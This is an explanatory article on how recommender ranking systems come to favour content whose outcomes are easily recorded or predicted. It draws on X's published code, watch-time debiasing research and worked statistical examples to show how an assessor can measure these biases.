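# Observability and predictability bias in recommender systems: how ranking comes to favour easily measured content, and how to measure it

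## What a ranking system optimises, and the bias in question

A recommender system is software that picks a few items to show each user from a collection too large to look through. Facebook, YouTube, TikTok and X use recommender systems to build their feeds, and many shops, music services and news apps use them too. The ranking system is the part of the recommender that scores each candidate item for a given user and sorts the items by score.

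A ranking system works from records of behaviour, such as whether a user finished a video, liked it, commented on it or swiped it away. From many such records, a statistical model estimates what the user will do with the next video. The platform has no record of what the user thought of a video, and some content affects people in ways that leave no record at all. A system that favours recorded effects over equally valuable unrecorded ones has an observability bias. A system has a predictability bias if it favours content for which the model predicts behaviour well over equally valuable content for which it predicts behaviour poorly, even when both leave plenty of records. "Value" in both definitions means how much the user would, on reflection, want the platform to have shown the item, whatever they did with it at the time.

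### One post on its way through a feed

X is the easiest large platform to study from the inside because it has published much of its code. *A Code-Level Audit of X* (Bekavac and Mayer, 2026) traces a single post through the 2025 version, which has about 615,000 lines of code. When a user opens the "For You" feed, the software gathers about 1,700 candidate posts. Some come from accounts the user follows, and similarity models find the rest elsewhere on the platform.

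Suppose one candidate is a long essay about pensions, posted in full by someone the user does not follow. Hard-coded rules drop it if it is more than 48 hours old or the user has already seen it. If it passes these rules, other services add information about the post, its author and the user. A model uses this information to estimate 15 probabilities, including the chances that the user will like the essay, reply to it or repost it.

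Fifteen numbers do not make an order, so the system multiplies each probability by a weight and adds up the results. This formula is the value function. X (2026), in the documentation of its newer code, writes it as

Final score = Σ (weight_i × P(action_i))

where P(action_i) is the predicted probability of an action. Blocking, muting and reporting carry negative weights. X withholds the weights it now uses, but a file that accompanied the 2023 code listed some, and on the reading that Bekavac and Mayer repeat, a reply counted for as much as 27 likes and a reply that the post's author engaged with for as much as 150.

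The effect of these weights can be illustrated with invented probabilities. If the essay has a 0.5% chance of a like, 0.05% of a reply and 0.01% of a reply that its author engages with, and a like is worth 1, its score is 0.005 + 0.0135 + 0.015, or about 0.034. A post that starts an argument might have the same chance of a like but a 0.3% chance of a reply and 0.06% of a reply that its author engages with. Its score would be 0.176, more than five times as high. The 2025 code also multiplies the scores of posts from accounts the user does not follow by 0.75 by default, which lowers the essay's score to 0.025. The system then sorts the posts, removes any that its filters flag as spam or gore, and adds advertisements.

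Other platforms use broadly similar designs, though the details differ. *Large Language Models, and LLM-Based Agents, Should Be Used* (Lazar, Thorburn and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual value function as a weighted sum of predicted engagement (clicks, likes, comments, watch time), survey-based signals of quality, and scores from classifiers that enforce the platform's policies. Engagement is the main component, and Arvind Narayanan's 2023 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, *Understanding Social Media Recommendation Algorithms*, gives a good reason for this. A firm cannot connect its long-term aims to the decision about which post to show one person at one moment, but it can use engagement to assess every post in the feed.

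An outcome is anything that happens to a user because the platform showed her a post, such as liking it or rethinking her retirement. A signal is an outcome that the platform records and uses. Each recorded instance ("this user, this post, no like") is a label, and engineers train the next version of the model on these labels. The platform doesn't record that she rethought her retirement, so that outcome never becomes a signal and the next model isn't trained on it.

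### Four things a platform can maximise

Engineers usually test a change to the ranking before deciding to keep it. In a controlled experiment, or A/B test, a random subset of users gets the changed ranking, the others keep the old one, and the platform compares the two groups. Because users are assigned at random, a difference too large to be luck must come from the change. Reading the code is not enough to determine a change's effect. For example, the code Twitter released in 2023 multiplied the scores of paying subscribers by two or four, but the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter Showed Us Its Algorithm* warned against reading this as two to four times the audience. The effect on reach could be smaller or larger, and only Twitter could know it, if it had run the test.

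An A/B test needs its own metric, which may differ from the one in the value function. Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues (2024), in *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking*, drew on a workshop with people from seven platforms and distinguished four levels at which a firm can have an objective.

| Level | What the platform does with it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Company goal | Sets a target for a team or the whole firm | Daily active users |
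| Holdback goal | Compares users over 6–12 months with a group that did not get the new features | Difference in daily active users |
| Launch metric | Decides after a test of 1–2 weeks whether to keep a change | Difference in clicks |
| Value function | Scores one item for one user | Predicted probability of a click |

Someone who says that a platform "maximises engagement" may therefore be right about the value function and wrong about the company goal. The levels can also diverge. Cunningham and colleagues report that YouTube once lowered the scores of videos it classed as "trashy" or tabloid-style. Watch time was down 0.5% after three weeks, but by three months it had recovered and exceeded that of a holdout group. A two-week test on watch time would probably have led YouTube to reject the change.

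Looking at the value function is therefore not enough to assess the two biases. A platform could add a term for the predicted answer to "was this worth your time?", which would help the pensions essay, and then reject the change because the launch test counted clicks.

### Lerman's claim

The phrase "observability and predictability bias" comes from Kristina Lerman's paper *Functional Misalignment in Human-AI Interactions on Digital Platforms* (April 2026). Lerman asks why systems that predict behaviour well can still serve people badly. She attributes this to a mismatch between what the systems optimise, which is predictable behaviour, and the human goals the predictions are meant to serve. She proposes three mechanisms: observability and predictability bias; feedback loops, in which the ranking shapes the behaviour that later models learn from; and collective effects, such as polarisation,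 which she expects when these loops run across millions of people.

Her account of the first mechanism uses a distinction between two styles of thinking that the psychologist Daniel Kahneman made famous. System 1 is fast and automatic, as when someone flinches at an insult or taps on a pretty picture. System 2 is slow and deliberate, takes effort, and tends to give way when a person is tired, overloaded or upset. In Narayanan's example from TikTok, a user swipes past a medical expert who is recommending a flu shot, because the expert does not look like her idea of one, and lingers on an angry video that she enjoys in the moment and regrets later. The log records the swipe and the lingering but not the regret.

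Lerman argues that platforms treat what people do as a sign of what they prefer, although behaviour is a mixture of System 1 and System 2. System 1 behaviour is more immediate, more frequent and more similar across users, which makes it easier to predict, especially when people face more information than they can handle. Lerman concludes that a model trained to predict behaviour will mostly learn quick reactions, and a feed built on its predictions will mostly cater to them.

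Most of this is plausible, but the paper is a framework and research agenda with no measurements of its own. Its argument depends on the premise that quick reactions are easier to predict than considered judgments, which needs empirical evidence. The argument also treats two separate mechanisms as one.

### An essay and a lecture

The user reads the pensions essay in the feed, changes her mind, and scrolls on without a click, a like or a comment. At most the platform records how long the text stayed on her screen, which would look the same if she had put the phone down to answer the door. The model may be right to give a very low probability of a click, but the essay still scores badly because the formula doesn't include what made it worth showing. This is observability bias, and Lazar and colleagues describe an extreme case, in which people want a public sphere that supports democratic deliberation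 but no single action in the feed would show that they do.

Of 1,000 users, for example, 50 might love a recorded lecture on medieval bookkeeping and watch it to the end. The platform records complete views, so nothing is missing from the log, but the model cannot predict which 50 users these are and gives all 1,000 the same probability, 5%. A cooking video also has 50 devoted viewers among the 1,000, who value it exactly as much, but their histories make them easier to identify. The model gives 100 people, including all 50 who love the video, a 50% chance each, and gives the other 900 zero. If an item needs 20% to reach the visible part of the feed, the cooking video reaches those 100 people and the lecture reaches nobody. This difference is predictability bias, and it depends on stiff competition, because with a threshold below 5% the lecture would have reached everyone.

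A prediction is calibrated if it equals the average outcome among all the cases that received it. If the prediction is 5%, for example, then 5% of the users given it watch to the end. The predictions for both the lecture and the cooking video are calibrated, so an assessor who checks only calibration will find nothing wrong. Explained variance, or R², is the share of the variance in outcomes between users that the predictions account for. It is zero for the lecture, because every user gets the same prediction. For the cooking video, the predictions have a variance of 0.0225 and the outcomes have a variance of 0.0475, so R² is about 47%.

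Real predictions can be far weaker than that. One platform told Cunningham and colleagues' workshop that its predicted survey answers typically correlate at about 0.2 with the actual ones. That is an R² of 4%, though a single survey answer depends a good deal on chance, so the share of the real differences captured must be somewhat higher. Narayanan cites a 2016 attempt to predict how many retweets a tweet would get. The best model explained at most half the variance and did hardly better than one that used only facts about the tweet's author.

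The two biases need different fixes. More data about who enjoys lectures, or a better model, could bring the bookkeeping lecture to its 50 admirers. Neither would help the essay unless the platform began to record something new, for instance by asking readers. Lerman argues that more behavioural data and more accurate prediction will not fix the misalignment, and may even speed it up, because what people do is a skewed guide to what they want. She is right about the essay, but the claim is too strong for the lecture, because there the recorded behaviour was a good guide to value and the model failed to predict it.

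### Popularity bias, and the older complaint about engagement

Both biases are easy to confuse with popularity bias, in which items that already have many views or likes get more exposure because of it. The 2006 MusicLab experiment by Salganik, Dodds and Watts shows popularity bias almost in isolation. Participants rated unknown songs in a list ordered by earlier downloads. As Lerman recounts it, a few songs came to dominate, but which ones varied widely between identical runs, and the songs' quality, as measured in a control group, predicted their success poorly. The experiment recorded downloads in the same way for every song and used no model to predict anyone's taste, so neither of the other two biases was needed to produce this result.

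The system can favour one of two minute-old posts because it is the kind people tend to click on, even though neither has had time to become popular. In practice this effect overlaps with popularity bias, since an item with a long history also gives the model more data to learn from. To separate the two, an assessor has to compare items with similar numbers of past interactions.

A broader complaint is that engagement is not the same as value. In *The Inversion Problem*, Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues (2023) describe recommenders as predicting clicks while their makers hope to find preferences. *Recommended Selves* (2026) gives a philosophical version, in which behavioural signals correlate poorly with second-order desires, meaning a person's wishes about which of her desires should move her to act. Stanford HAI's *Your For You Algorithm Disagrees With You* reports empirical support from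 a study in which the content of X's feed did not match users' stated values.

All of that could be true of a system with neither bias, because a bias is a difference between kinds of content. Suppose users click on a tenth of the items they value and on nothing else. Clicks then miss 90% of the items users value, but a ranking by clicks still treats essays and videos alike. Now suppose users click on 18% of the videos they value and 2% of the essays. If the two kinds are equally common among the items they value, the overall rate is still a tenth, but essays rank far below videos that users value just as much. We can't distinguish these two cases by the average correlation between engagement and value, however low it is.

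### What an assessor has to ask, and in what order

The analysis starts with what the platform records, because no later stage can recover an outcome that was never logged. The next step is to check which recorded outcomes the model predicts well, and for which kinds of content. The weights and test metrics come third, because a signal that is recorded and predicted well can still have no effect if its weight is zero or the launch tests ignore it. Retraining follows, because each new model learns from a feed that its predecessor arranged, which may widen or narrow the gap between kinds of content. The last step is to measure that gap as the number of places in the feed that one kind of content loses to another that users value no more. This step comes last because engineers can't tell what to repair until they know what causes the gap.

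## Finding which outcomes leave a record

An assessor can find out which outcomes a platform records by first listing the outcomes that users might value. For each type of content, the assessor then checks whether the platform records each outcome, how soon, for what share of the users who experience it, and whether the platform can trace it to the item that caused it. The list has to come from users and the people who make the content, because a list taken from the platform's own log would leave out the outcomes that the platform doesn't record.

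The table covers two outcomes for each of four types of content on an imaginary app. The entries are judgements about how such apps usually work. On a real platform, the assessor would replace "few" and "most" with percentages.

| Content | Outcome the user values | What the platform records | How soon | For what share of these users | Traceable to the item? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short video | Enjoys watching it | Watch time, replays, swipes | Seconds | Nearly all | Yes |
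| Short video | Cooks the recipe in it | Nothing, or an earlier "save" | Days | Few | Only through the save |
| Long article | Finds it absorbing | Time on the page | Minutes | Most who open it, few who read it in the feed | Yes |
| Long article | Changes her mind | Nothing | Weeks | None | No |
| Friend's photo | Is glad to see it | A like, or a pause in scrolling | Seconds | Those who tap "like" | Partly, as other posts share the screen |
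| Friend's photo | Phones the friend | Nothing | Hours or days | None | No |
| Podcast episode | Enjoys it on the way to work | Minutes played | An hour | Most who listen in the app | Yes |
| Podcast episode | Follows the show for months | Repeated plays | Weeks | Most who stay with the app | To the show, hardly to the episode |

To compare rows, an assessor can calculate the coverage of each outcome, which is the share of all its occurrences that become labels in time for the next model to learn from them:

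Coverage = share recorded × share of those that arrive in time × share of those traced to the right item

Suppose 1,000 people discover a podcast that they will follow for months, and 800 of them listen in the app. The platform trains its model on one week of behaviour. Of the 800, 200 come back within that week, and the platform can link 150 of those returns to the original recommendation. Coverage is then 150 out of 1,000, or 15%. If 1,000 people enjoy a short video and the platform can link a watch time to the video for 980 of them, coverage is 98%. The model gets more than six times as many labels from the video as from the podcast, even though each pleased 1,000 people. A platform could partly correct for this by giving the podcast's labels more weight, so a gap in coverage suggests observability bias but doesn't prove it.

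### How outcomes go unrecorded

Often the user does nothing that the software can detect. In *Seeing Like an Algorithm*, the technology writer Eugene Wei (2020) gives the example of someone who opens a Facebook post, considers disagreeing violently in the comments, remembers that the author is a coworker and moves on. Facebook records that she opened the post but not that she hated it. Good outcomes can go unrecorded too, as when the reader of the pensions essay changed her mind and scrolled on.

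Other outcomes happen off the platform. TikTok makes it easy to download a video and send it to a friend through another app, and Wei points out that TikTok keeps a record of the share. The conversation that follows happens elsewhere. Some effects also take weeks to appear, and by then the platform may have retrained its model several times.

Even when a platform records an outcome, it may not be able to tell which item caused it. If a user reads sixty posts in an evening and comes back the next day, the platform records one return that any of the sixty posts might have caused. In a separate note on ranking by engagement, Cunningham points out that a platform can never directly observe how much one item contributed to a user's long-run retention and has to infer it from experiments. Shared accounts cause a similar problem, since the platform can't tell whose taste it is learning.

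Finally, some people rarely click on anything. Cunningham and colleagues report that a small fraction of users and items commonly accounts for most of the engagement on a platform. A user who rarely clicks may value her feed as much as anyone but leave almost no record of what she liked.

These causes can combine. If the pensions reader moves her savings a month later, she does it at her bank, after reading three other essays, and she probably doesn't tap "like" on articles about annuities.

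### Why platforms rely on behaviour

Early recommenders often asked people for ratings, such as one to five stars. Researchers call these ratings explicit feedback, and records of ordinary behaviour implicit feedback. *Collaborative Filtering for Implicit Feedback Datasets* (Hu, Koren and Volinsky, 2008) argues for using implicit feedback because users are reluctant to rate things and some systems have no means of asking. Its data came from about 300,000 television set-top boxes, which recorded the channel and the time but not what viewers thought.

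They were frank about the weaknesses of such data. A television may be on while the viewer is asleep, and someone may buy a book as a gift. A large number doesn't mean a strong preference either, because a person's favourite programme may be a film she watches once, while she watches a series she merely likes every week. Hu and colleagues took the amount of behaviour as a measure of confidence instead. If a viewer has watched any of a programme, their model assumes a preference of 1, and otherwise a preference of 0. In the simpler of their two formulas, the confidence in that assumption is

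c = 1 + 40r

where r is the number of times she has watched the programme. Half a programme gives a confidence of 21, two full viewings give 81, and a programme she has never watched gives 1. The model then looks for a description of each viewer and each programme that reproduces these preferences, with errors counting in proportion to confidence.

Hu and colleagues tested this treatment by training the model on four weeks of viewing and ranking the programmes for the following week. The programmes people then watched were, on average, 8.6% of the way down the model's list, compared with 50% for a random order. For a similar model that treated the raw amount of viewing as the preference, the average was 13.4%. Hu and colleagues also gave less weight to programmes that came on after a viewer had stopped changing channels, so that the third programme in a row counted for half and the fifth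 for almost nothing.

The model's treatment of unwatched programmes matters most for observability bias. Hu and colleagues had to include these programmes because most of the evidence of dislike is among them. But a viewer may have skipped a programme because she disliked it or because she had never heard of it, and the model assumes a preference of 0 in both cases, with low confidence. A feed that trains on likes does something similar when it stores "no like" as a label. When an outcome goes unrecorded, as when the pensions essay changed a reader's mind, the next round of training therefore treats the item as one she probably had no use for, though only on weak evidence.

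Ekstrand and Willemsen (2016), in *Behaviorism is Not Enough*, object to ignoring what users say when it disagrees with what they do. They accept that behavioural data is far more plentiful than ratings and that recommendations based on it get a better response in many applications, but argue that the same behaviour can have opposite meanings. Their example, from a 2014 talk by Neil Hunt, is Netflix's key metric of whether users watched films. That metric can't distinguish a user who gets value from the service from one who is addicted to it.

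If a user says she wants fewer angry posts but keeps reading them, Ekstrand and Willemsen see two possible explanations. She may not know what she wants, in which case her behaviour is the better guide. Or she may want to break the habit, in which case recommendations based on her behaviour will reinforce it. More data on what she reads cannot show which explanation is right, though a survey might. Hu and colleagues made a similar concession in 2008, writing that the standard tests measure how well a model predicts future behaviour, which is not what a recommender is for.

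The objection is right that behaviour can be ambiguous, but the paper supports its argument with few measurements. Ambiguity alone isn't observability bias, so the inventory has to show that the record is worse for one type of content than for another.

### Screens that produce labels

How much a platform can record depends partly on its screen design. In a scrolling feed like Facebook's, several posts are visible at once, and Wei notes that the software can't detect which one the user is looking at. If she does nothing, the platform can't determine whether she disliked a post or never noticed it. TikTok fills the screen with one video that plays automatically, so whatever the user does next is a response to that video. If she swipes before it ends, she was probably not interested, and if she lets it loop, she probably was. She can also share it, look at the creator's profile or tap an icon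 to find other videos with the same music. Because each swipe serves as a label for a video, even a user who never presses a button produces hundreds of labels in an evening.

Wei calls this "algorithm-friendly design" and contrasts it with the usual aim of removing friction. Showing one item at a time is slower than scrolling, but it gives TikTok a clear negative signal. He thinks feeds with only a "like" button lack that signal. Anyone who opens the apps can check his description of the screens, but he was writing as an outsider, so his claim that this design explains the quality of TikTok's recommendations is an inference.

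An assessor should therefore make a separate inventory for each screen, since the same content can be easy to observe on one and hard on another. When someone pauses on a friend's photo in a scrolling feed, the pause is ambiguous, but when the photo fills the screen, the platform can record an exact viewing time. Full-screen display helps less with a long article, because a swipe after four seconds shows that the opening didn't appeal but not whether the reader would have valued the rest. A platform that moves from a scrolling feed to full-screen items may improve its records for every type of content and still widen the gap in how well it observes each type.

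### YouTube's move from clicks to watch time

Before 2012, YouTube ranked videos by how likely people were to click on them. A click comes before the user has seen any of the video, so it records the appeal of the title and thumbnail. Misleading and sexualised thumbnails became ubiquitous, as Narayanan's essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute recounts. YouTube then began optimising for watch time, which counts as zero if the user doesn't click.

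Ranking by expected watch time instead of clicks can reverse the order of two videos. Suppose 10% of users shown a video with a lurid thumbnail click on it and watch for 20 seconds on average, while 4% of users shown a plainly titled lecture click on it and watch for 300 seconds on average. The lurid video gets two and a half times as many clicks per user shown, but its expected watch time is 0.10 × 20 = 2 seconds per user, compared with 0.04 × 300 = 12 seconds for the lecture.

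According to Cunningham and colleagues, who rely on YouTube's own later account, clicks fell at first and retention rose in the long run. This supports the idea that watch time was a better guide than clicks to whether a video kept its promise, but it doesn't settle why YouTube made the change. Gamba, Romero and Schoenebeck (2026), in *Agentic AI*, describe two explanations that may both be true: watch time better reflects the quality of the user's experience, and longer sessions have room for more advertisements. They add that researchers still disagree about whether watch time promotes videos that hold people's attention but that they don't value afterwards.

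### How the length of a video distorts the record

Watch time is also limited by a video's length, since nobody can watch a 15-second video for a minute unless it loops. Suppose viewers watch an average of 12 seconds of a 15-second joke, and 70% finish it. They watch an average of 60 seconds of a five-minute explainer, and 10% finish it. The explainer scores five times as high on watch time and the joke scores seven times as high on completion rate, but neither metric measures which video people were more glad to have seen.

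Studies of real platforms find both effects. *Deconfounding Duration Bias in Watch-time Prediction for Video Recommendation* (Zhan, Pei and colleagues, 2022) used more than 20 billion views on Kuaishou, a large Chinese video app, to show that watch time rises with video length. Over 11 months, the app had shifted its recommendations towards longer videos. When *DVR* (2022) ranked videos by predicted watch time, people who mainly made short videos got less than 20% of the recommendations, and hardly any when the list was brief. Narayanan suggests the opposite effect on TikTok, where reliance on completion may explain why videos under 15 seconds still dominated after the app lifted its limit on length. That evidence is indirect, because short videos are also easier to make. *Alleviating Video-Length Effect for Micro-video Recommendation* (2023) concludes that completion rates can fairly compare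 only videos of similar length.

A yes-or-no label based on watch time still favours longer videos. *Leveraging Watch-time Feedback for Short-Video Recommendations* (2023) describes a "long view" label for views that last longer than 75% of all views. If that threshold is 40 seconds, a view of a 15-second video gets the label only if the person watches the video almost three times.

Zhan and colleagues correct for length by comparing each view with views of videos of similar length. They group the data by video duration and convert each watch time into a quantile, the share of views in the same group that lasted no longer. Watching 12 seconds of the joke might be at 0.8 in its group, and watching 60 seconds of the explainer at 0.5 in its group. One model then learns to predict quantiles for all the groups. When a user opens the app, the method predicts a quantile for each candidate video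 and converts it back into seconds using the watch times in that video's group.

This last step limits the correction. A prediction of 0.8 for the joke becomes 12 seconds, a prediction of 0.5 for the explainer becomes 60 seconds, and Kuaishou ranked videos by the predicted seconds. Zhan and colleagues intend this because they regard the effect of length on watch time as natural. They want to remove only the distortion caused by the platform showing long videos too often. Their method reduced the average prediction error by about 6% compared with a model that predicts seconds directly. In a 24-hour live test, it raised total watch time by 0.746%, compared with about 0.1% for a typical improvement at Kuaishou. Likes, follows, shares and comments did not change significantly. The results show that the platform became better at finding videos people would watch for longer, but the test did not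 measure whether people valued those videos more.

A viewer who finishes a ten-second clip might have watched for eleven seconds or ten minutes if it had been longer, but the log records ten seconds either way. According to *Counteracting Duration Bias in Video Recommendation via Counterfactual Watch Time* (2024), earlier corrections treated such completed views as a sign of high interest and so underrated longer videos. The paper proposes estimating how long each person would have watched if the video had not ended. In its tests, most of the earlier methods beat direct prediction for videos under 30 seconds but did worse on longer ones.

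*Relative Advantage Debiasing for Watch-Time Prediction in Short-Video Recommendation* (Liu, Han and colleagues, 2025), from TikTok's owner ByteDance, compares how long a user watches a video with how long other people watch it and how long the same user watches videos of similar length. Suppose a user watches a lecture for longer than 90% of its viewers do, and for longer than she watches 70% of similarly long videos. The method converts 0.9 and 0.7 into positions on a bell curve (1.28 and 0.52), adds them, divides by √2 to get 1.28, and converts the result back into a quantile of about 0.90. This quantile can serve directly as the ranking score, so a long video gets no bonus for its length.

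Liu and colleagues prove that when a video is compared only with itself, its labels average one half, whatever its length, category or popularity. That would remove any advantage that videos have over essay readings or that long videos have over short ones, but it would also remove the advantage that a video nearly everyone finds worth watching should have over one nearly everyone finds dull. The proof also assumes that no two watch times are equal. If 90% of viewers stop exactly at the end of a ten-second clip, the formula gives all of them the highest possible label, so the clip's average is about 0.9 and short videos regain their advantage.

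Kuaishou's more recent *DADF* (Yang, Lv and colleagues, 2026) has a different aim. It leaves the existing watch-time model unchanged and multiplies that model's predictions by a correction factor from a second model. For example, a factor of 1.5 raises a prediction of 20 seconds to 30. In three live tests, the correction raised the average time spent per device by 0.2% to 0.65%. Yang and colleagues state that they do not try to estimate interest independently of duration. An assessor who hears that a platform has "debiased" its watch time should therefore ask what it corrected and whether it now ranks by seconds or by quantiles.

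### Outcomes that arrive weeks later

Some outcomes leave a good record too late to be useful. Cunningham and colleagues describe an experiment in which Facebook ranked content for a random group of users with fewer quality checks, mainly leaving out those against clickbait and pages full of advertisements. These users were more active by most measures after a month, but less active after two years. A platform that decides after a month will therefore sometimes get the direction of an effect wrong, though it would learn very little if it waited two years for every result.

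A recommender system can shorten the wait for a late outcome by learning from older items how early signals relate to it. For example, a podcast company may want to find new shows that listeners will return to over two months. It can use older shows to work out how early listening relates to the two-month total, estimate that total for each new show, and revise the estimate as more listening comes in. Waiting the full two months would leave the company guessing about each new show for most of that time, while going by first-day plays would favour shows that people try once. A bandit algorithm, which repeatedly chooses between options that have done well and options it knows little about, can then use the estimates to decide which shows to try on more listeners.

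A simplified example with invented numbers shows why this helps. Two shows, A and B, each get 1,000 first-time listeners. On the first day, 400 people finish an episode of A and 250 finish one of B. Within a week, 50 of A's listeners and 120 of B's have come back. Suppose that for older shows, listeners who came back in the first week listened on ten more days on average, and those who didn't listened on one. The expected total is then 50 × 10 + 950 × 1 = 1,450 days of listening for A, and 120 × 10 + 880 × 1 = 2,080 for B. A has more first-day completions, but a week of returns is enough to show that B is probably the better show.

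The approach works only if the late outcome is eventually recorded, because the estimates need past examples where that outcome is known. It cannot help with the pensions reader, whose change of mind the platform would still not have recorded after two months. Repeated listening also reflects only one kind of value. It suits a weekly show but undervalues a single outstanding lecture, just as it would undervalue the favourite film in Hu and colleagues' example, which a viewer watches only once.

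### Mistakes in filling in the inventory

The easiest mistake is to count a logged event as a recorded outcome. An assessor can avoid this by checking whether the log would look different if the outcome had not happened. For example, a platform may log the time that every reader spends on every article, and an assessor may write "recorded, all users" beside "changes her mind". Suppose 60% of the readers who changed their minds spent more than three minutes on the page, and so did 50% of those who didn't. The platform can then learn almost nothing from the log about which readers changed their minds. Likes can be just as unclear. Cunningham and colleagues mention a user who likes a picture of a celebrity at the Grammys, which might mean that she likes the artist, the ceremony or the dress.

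Another mistake is to average over users who differ greatly in how active they are. Imagine 100 users who each value 50 articles. Ten of them tap "like" on 40 articles each, and the other 90 tap it on one each. The ten active users produce 400 of the 490 likes, or 82%, so if the other 90 have different tastes, the model will learn very little about them. Summary figures can obscure this imbalance. The average user likes about 10% of the articles she values, which looks sparse but usable, and every user has left at least one like.

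*Leveraging Watch-time Feedback* notes that even after a signal is corrected for content length, the labels of inactive users can all remain negative because none of their views passes the threshold. An assessor should therefore calculate coverage separately for heavy, moderate and light users within each type of content. If long articles appeal mostly to people who seldom click, the platform-wide average will make coverage of those articles look much better than it is.

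## How prediction accuracy decides which content reaches the top

Once a platform has recorded an outcome, its model still has to predict which items will produce that outcome for which users. Ranking by expected engagement does not in itself favour the items with the most certain predictions, because a value function that adds up weighted probabilities, like X's, has no term that rewards certainty. Suppose a user's chance of liking a cooking video is known to be 5%, while her chance of liking a lecture is equally likely to be 0% or 10%. Her expected chance is 5% for both items, so they get the same score.

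This objection is correct for two items with the same prediction, but accuracy affects which predictions the model makes. If a model can't tell the lectures apart, it gives them all a prediction close to the average lecture's, just as it gave all 1,000 users a 5% chance of finishing the lecture on medieval bookkeeping. A feed shows only the items with the highest scores, so an item with an average prediction rarely appears.

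### How accuracy spreads out the scores

Let the true response be how strongly a user really tends to engage with an item, apart from the luck of a particular evening. The model's prediction differs from the true response by some error. If the predictions are calibrated, the errors average zero at every level of prediction, so they are uncorrelated with the predictions and the variances add up:

Variance of true responses = variance of predictions + variance of errors

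R² is the share of the variance on the left that the predictions account for. If σ is the standard deviation of the true responses, a measure of how far they typically lie from their average, then

Standard deviation of predictions = σ√R²

Suppose 100,000 cooking videos and 100,000 lectures compete for places in a user's feed. The user's true responses to both types follow a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, so the lectures are as good as the cooking videos. The model has an R² of 0.64 for cooking videos and 0.16 for lectures. Its predictions therefore have a standard deviation of 0.8 for cooking videos and 0.4 for lectures.

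If an item needs a score above 1.2 to be shown, a cooking video has to score 1.5 standard deviations above average and a lecture has to score 3 standard deviations above average. On a bell curve, 6.7% of cooking videos (6,681 of 100,000) and 0.135% of lectures (135 of 100,000) score that high, so cooking videos take 98% of the places. With perfect knowledge, 11,507 items of each type would score above 1.2, and each type would have half the places. The feed therefore shows at most 135 of the 11,507 lectures that deserve a place, or about 1%.

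The size of the effect depends on how selective the feed is.

| Score needed | Cooking videos above it | Lectures above it | Cooking videos' share of places |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.4 | 69% | 84% | 45% |
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 0.4 | 31% | 16% | 66% |
| 0.8 | 16% | 2.3% | 87% |
| 1.2 | 6.7% | 0.135% | 98% |
| 1.6 | 2.3% | 0.003% | 99.9% |

A system that only removed the worst items would slightly favour lectures, because few of them have very low predictions. Feeds are much more selective. X gathers about 1,700 candidates, so a user who reads 60 posts sees 3.5% of them. The cut-off of 1.2 in the example is similarly selective, letting through 3.4% of all items.

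The example also assumes that both types have the same average response. Lectures would need a considerably higher average, 0.6 above that of cooking videos, to get as many places.

### When the less predictable content wins

Calibrated predictions stay close to the average when the model has little information. Statisticians call this shrinkage, and some systems don't do enough of it. For example, if two of a new video's first four viewers like it, its raw like rate is 50%. If most videos get likes from 5% of viewers, its true rate is almost certainly far below that. A list sorted by raw like rates would therefore have many barely watched videos at the top.

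If the model in the example used raw estimates, each equal to the true response plus a random error, the errors would add to the spread. Estimates that carry the same information as before would have a standard deviation of 1.25 for cooking videos and 2.5 for lectures. With a cut-off of 2.5, a cooking video's estimate would have to be two standard deviations above average, and a lecture's only one. This would let through 2.3% of cooking videos and 15.9% of lectures, so lectures, the less predictable type, would take 87% of the places.

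Emelianov, Gast and colleagues (2020), in *On Fair Selection in the Presence of Implicit Variance*, studied this problem for hiring and college admissions. In their model, two groups of candidates are equally good on average, but the employer can judge one group less precisely. They prove that an employer who picks the highest raw estimates will choose too many people from the less precisely judged group if there are places for fewer than half the candidates, and too few if there are places for more than half. An employer who knows how precise the estimates are can correct them with a formula that, in the terms used here, is

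Corrected estimate = R² × raw estimate + (1 − R²) × average

Correction reduces a raw estimate of 2.5 to 1.6 for a cooking video but to only 0.4 for a lecture. The corrected estimates have standard deviations of 0.8 and 0.4, as in the first calculation, so the type that the model predicts well has the advantage again. Emelianov and colleagues also prove this reversal.

The next table compares four ways to fill the same number of places, enough for about 9% of all items.

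| How the places are filled | Cooking videos' share of places | Average true response of items shown |
|---|---|---|
| Highest raw estimates | 13% | 0.77 |
| Half the places for each type | 50% | 1.08 |
| Highest corrected estimates | 87% | 1.19 |
| Perfect knowledge | 50% | 1.80 |

Reserving half the places for each type improves on ranking by the raw estimates, and Emelianov and colleagues prove that equal selection rates always do so in their model. But equal shares lower the average response by 9% compared with ranking by the corrected estimates.

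A low R² therefore doesn't determine whether a ranking favours predictable or unpredictable content. Lerman's claim that feeds favour predictable content holds for a selective feed with calibrated predictions, but it can fail if the model's predictions for rare or new content are too extreme. This is plausible when a model has few examples to learn from. *Choosing the Right Weights* (Milli, Pierson and Garg, 2023) shows that such noise should also affect how much weight a signal gets.

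### When users are the hard part to predict

Even with good data on the items, a model may misidentify the type of user it is serving. In *Preference Measurement Error, Concentration in Recommendation Systems, and Persuasion*, Haupt (2025) considers a platform with a majority and a minority group of users who want different content. The platform aims to give all users what they prefer, but has only a noisy measurement of each person's taste.

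If the noise affects both kinds of user in the same way, the minority's content never gets a larger share of recommendations than the minority's share of users, and it usually gets a smaller one. An unclear measurement most likely comes from someone in the majority, because there are more of them, so the platform recommends the majority's content. For example, suppose that 10% of users belong to the minority and that the average measurements for the two kinds of user are 1 apart. By Haupt's formula, the minority's content gets about 6% of recommendations when the standard deviation of the noise is 0.5, and under 1% when it is 1.

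Noise that affects the two kinds of user differently can have the opposite effect. Suppose all 100 minority users in a group of 1,000 have the same browsing pattern, and 99 majority users happen to have it too. A user with that pattern is slightly more likely than not to belong to the minority, so the platform recommends the minority's content to all 199, including the 99 majority users it has misclassified. Haupt proves that the minority's content can get at most twice the minority's share of users. An assessor who finds that a model is inaccurate for a niche subject therefore also has to check which users it misclassifies, and in which direction.

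### Whether "bias" is the right word

Sorting by calibrated predictions gives the highest expected response for any number of places, given the information the system has. When this sorting gives lectures 2% of the places, it isn't a mistake, because showing more lectures would get fewer likes. The predictions are also statistically unbiased.

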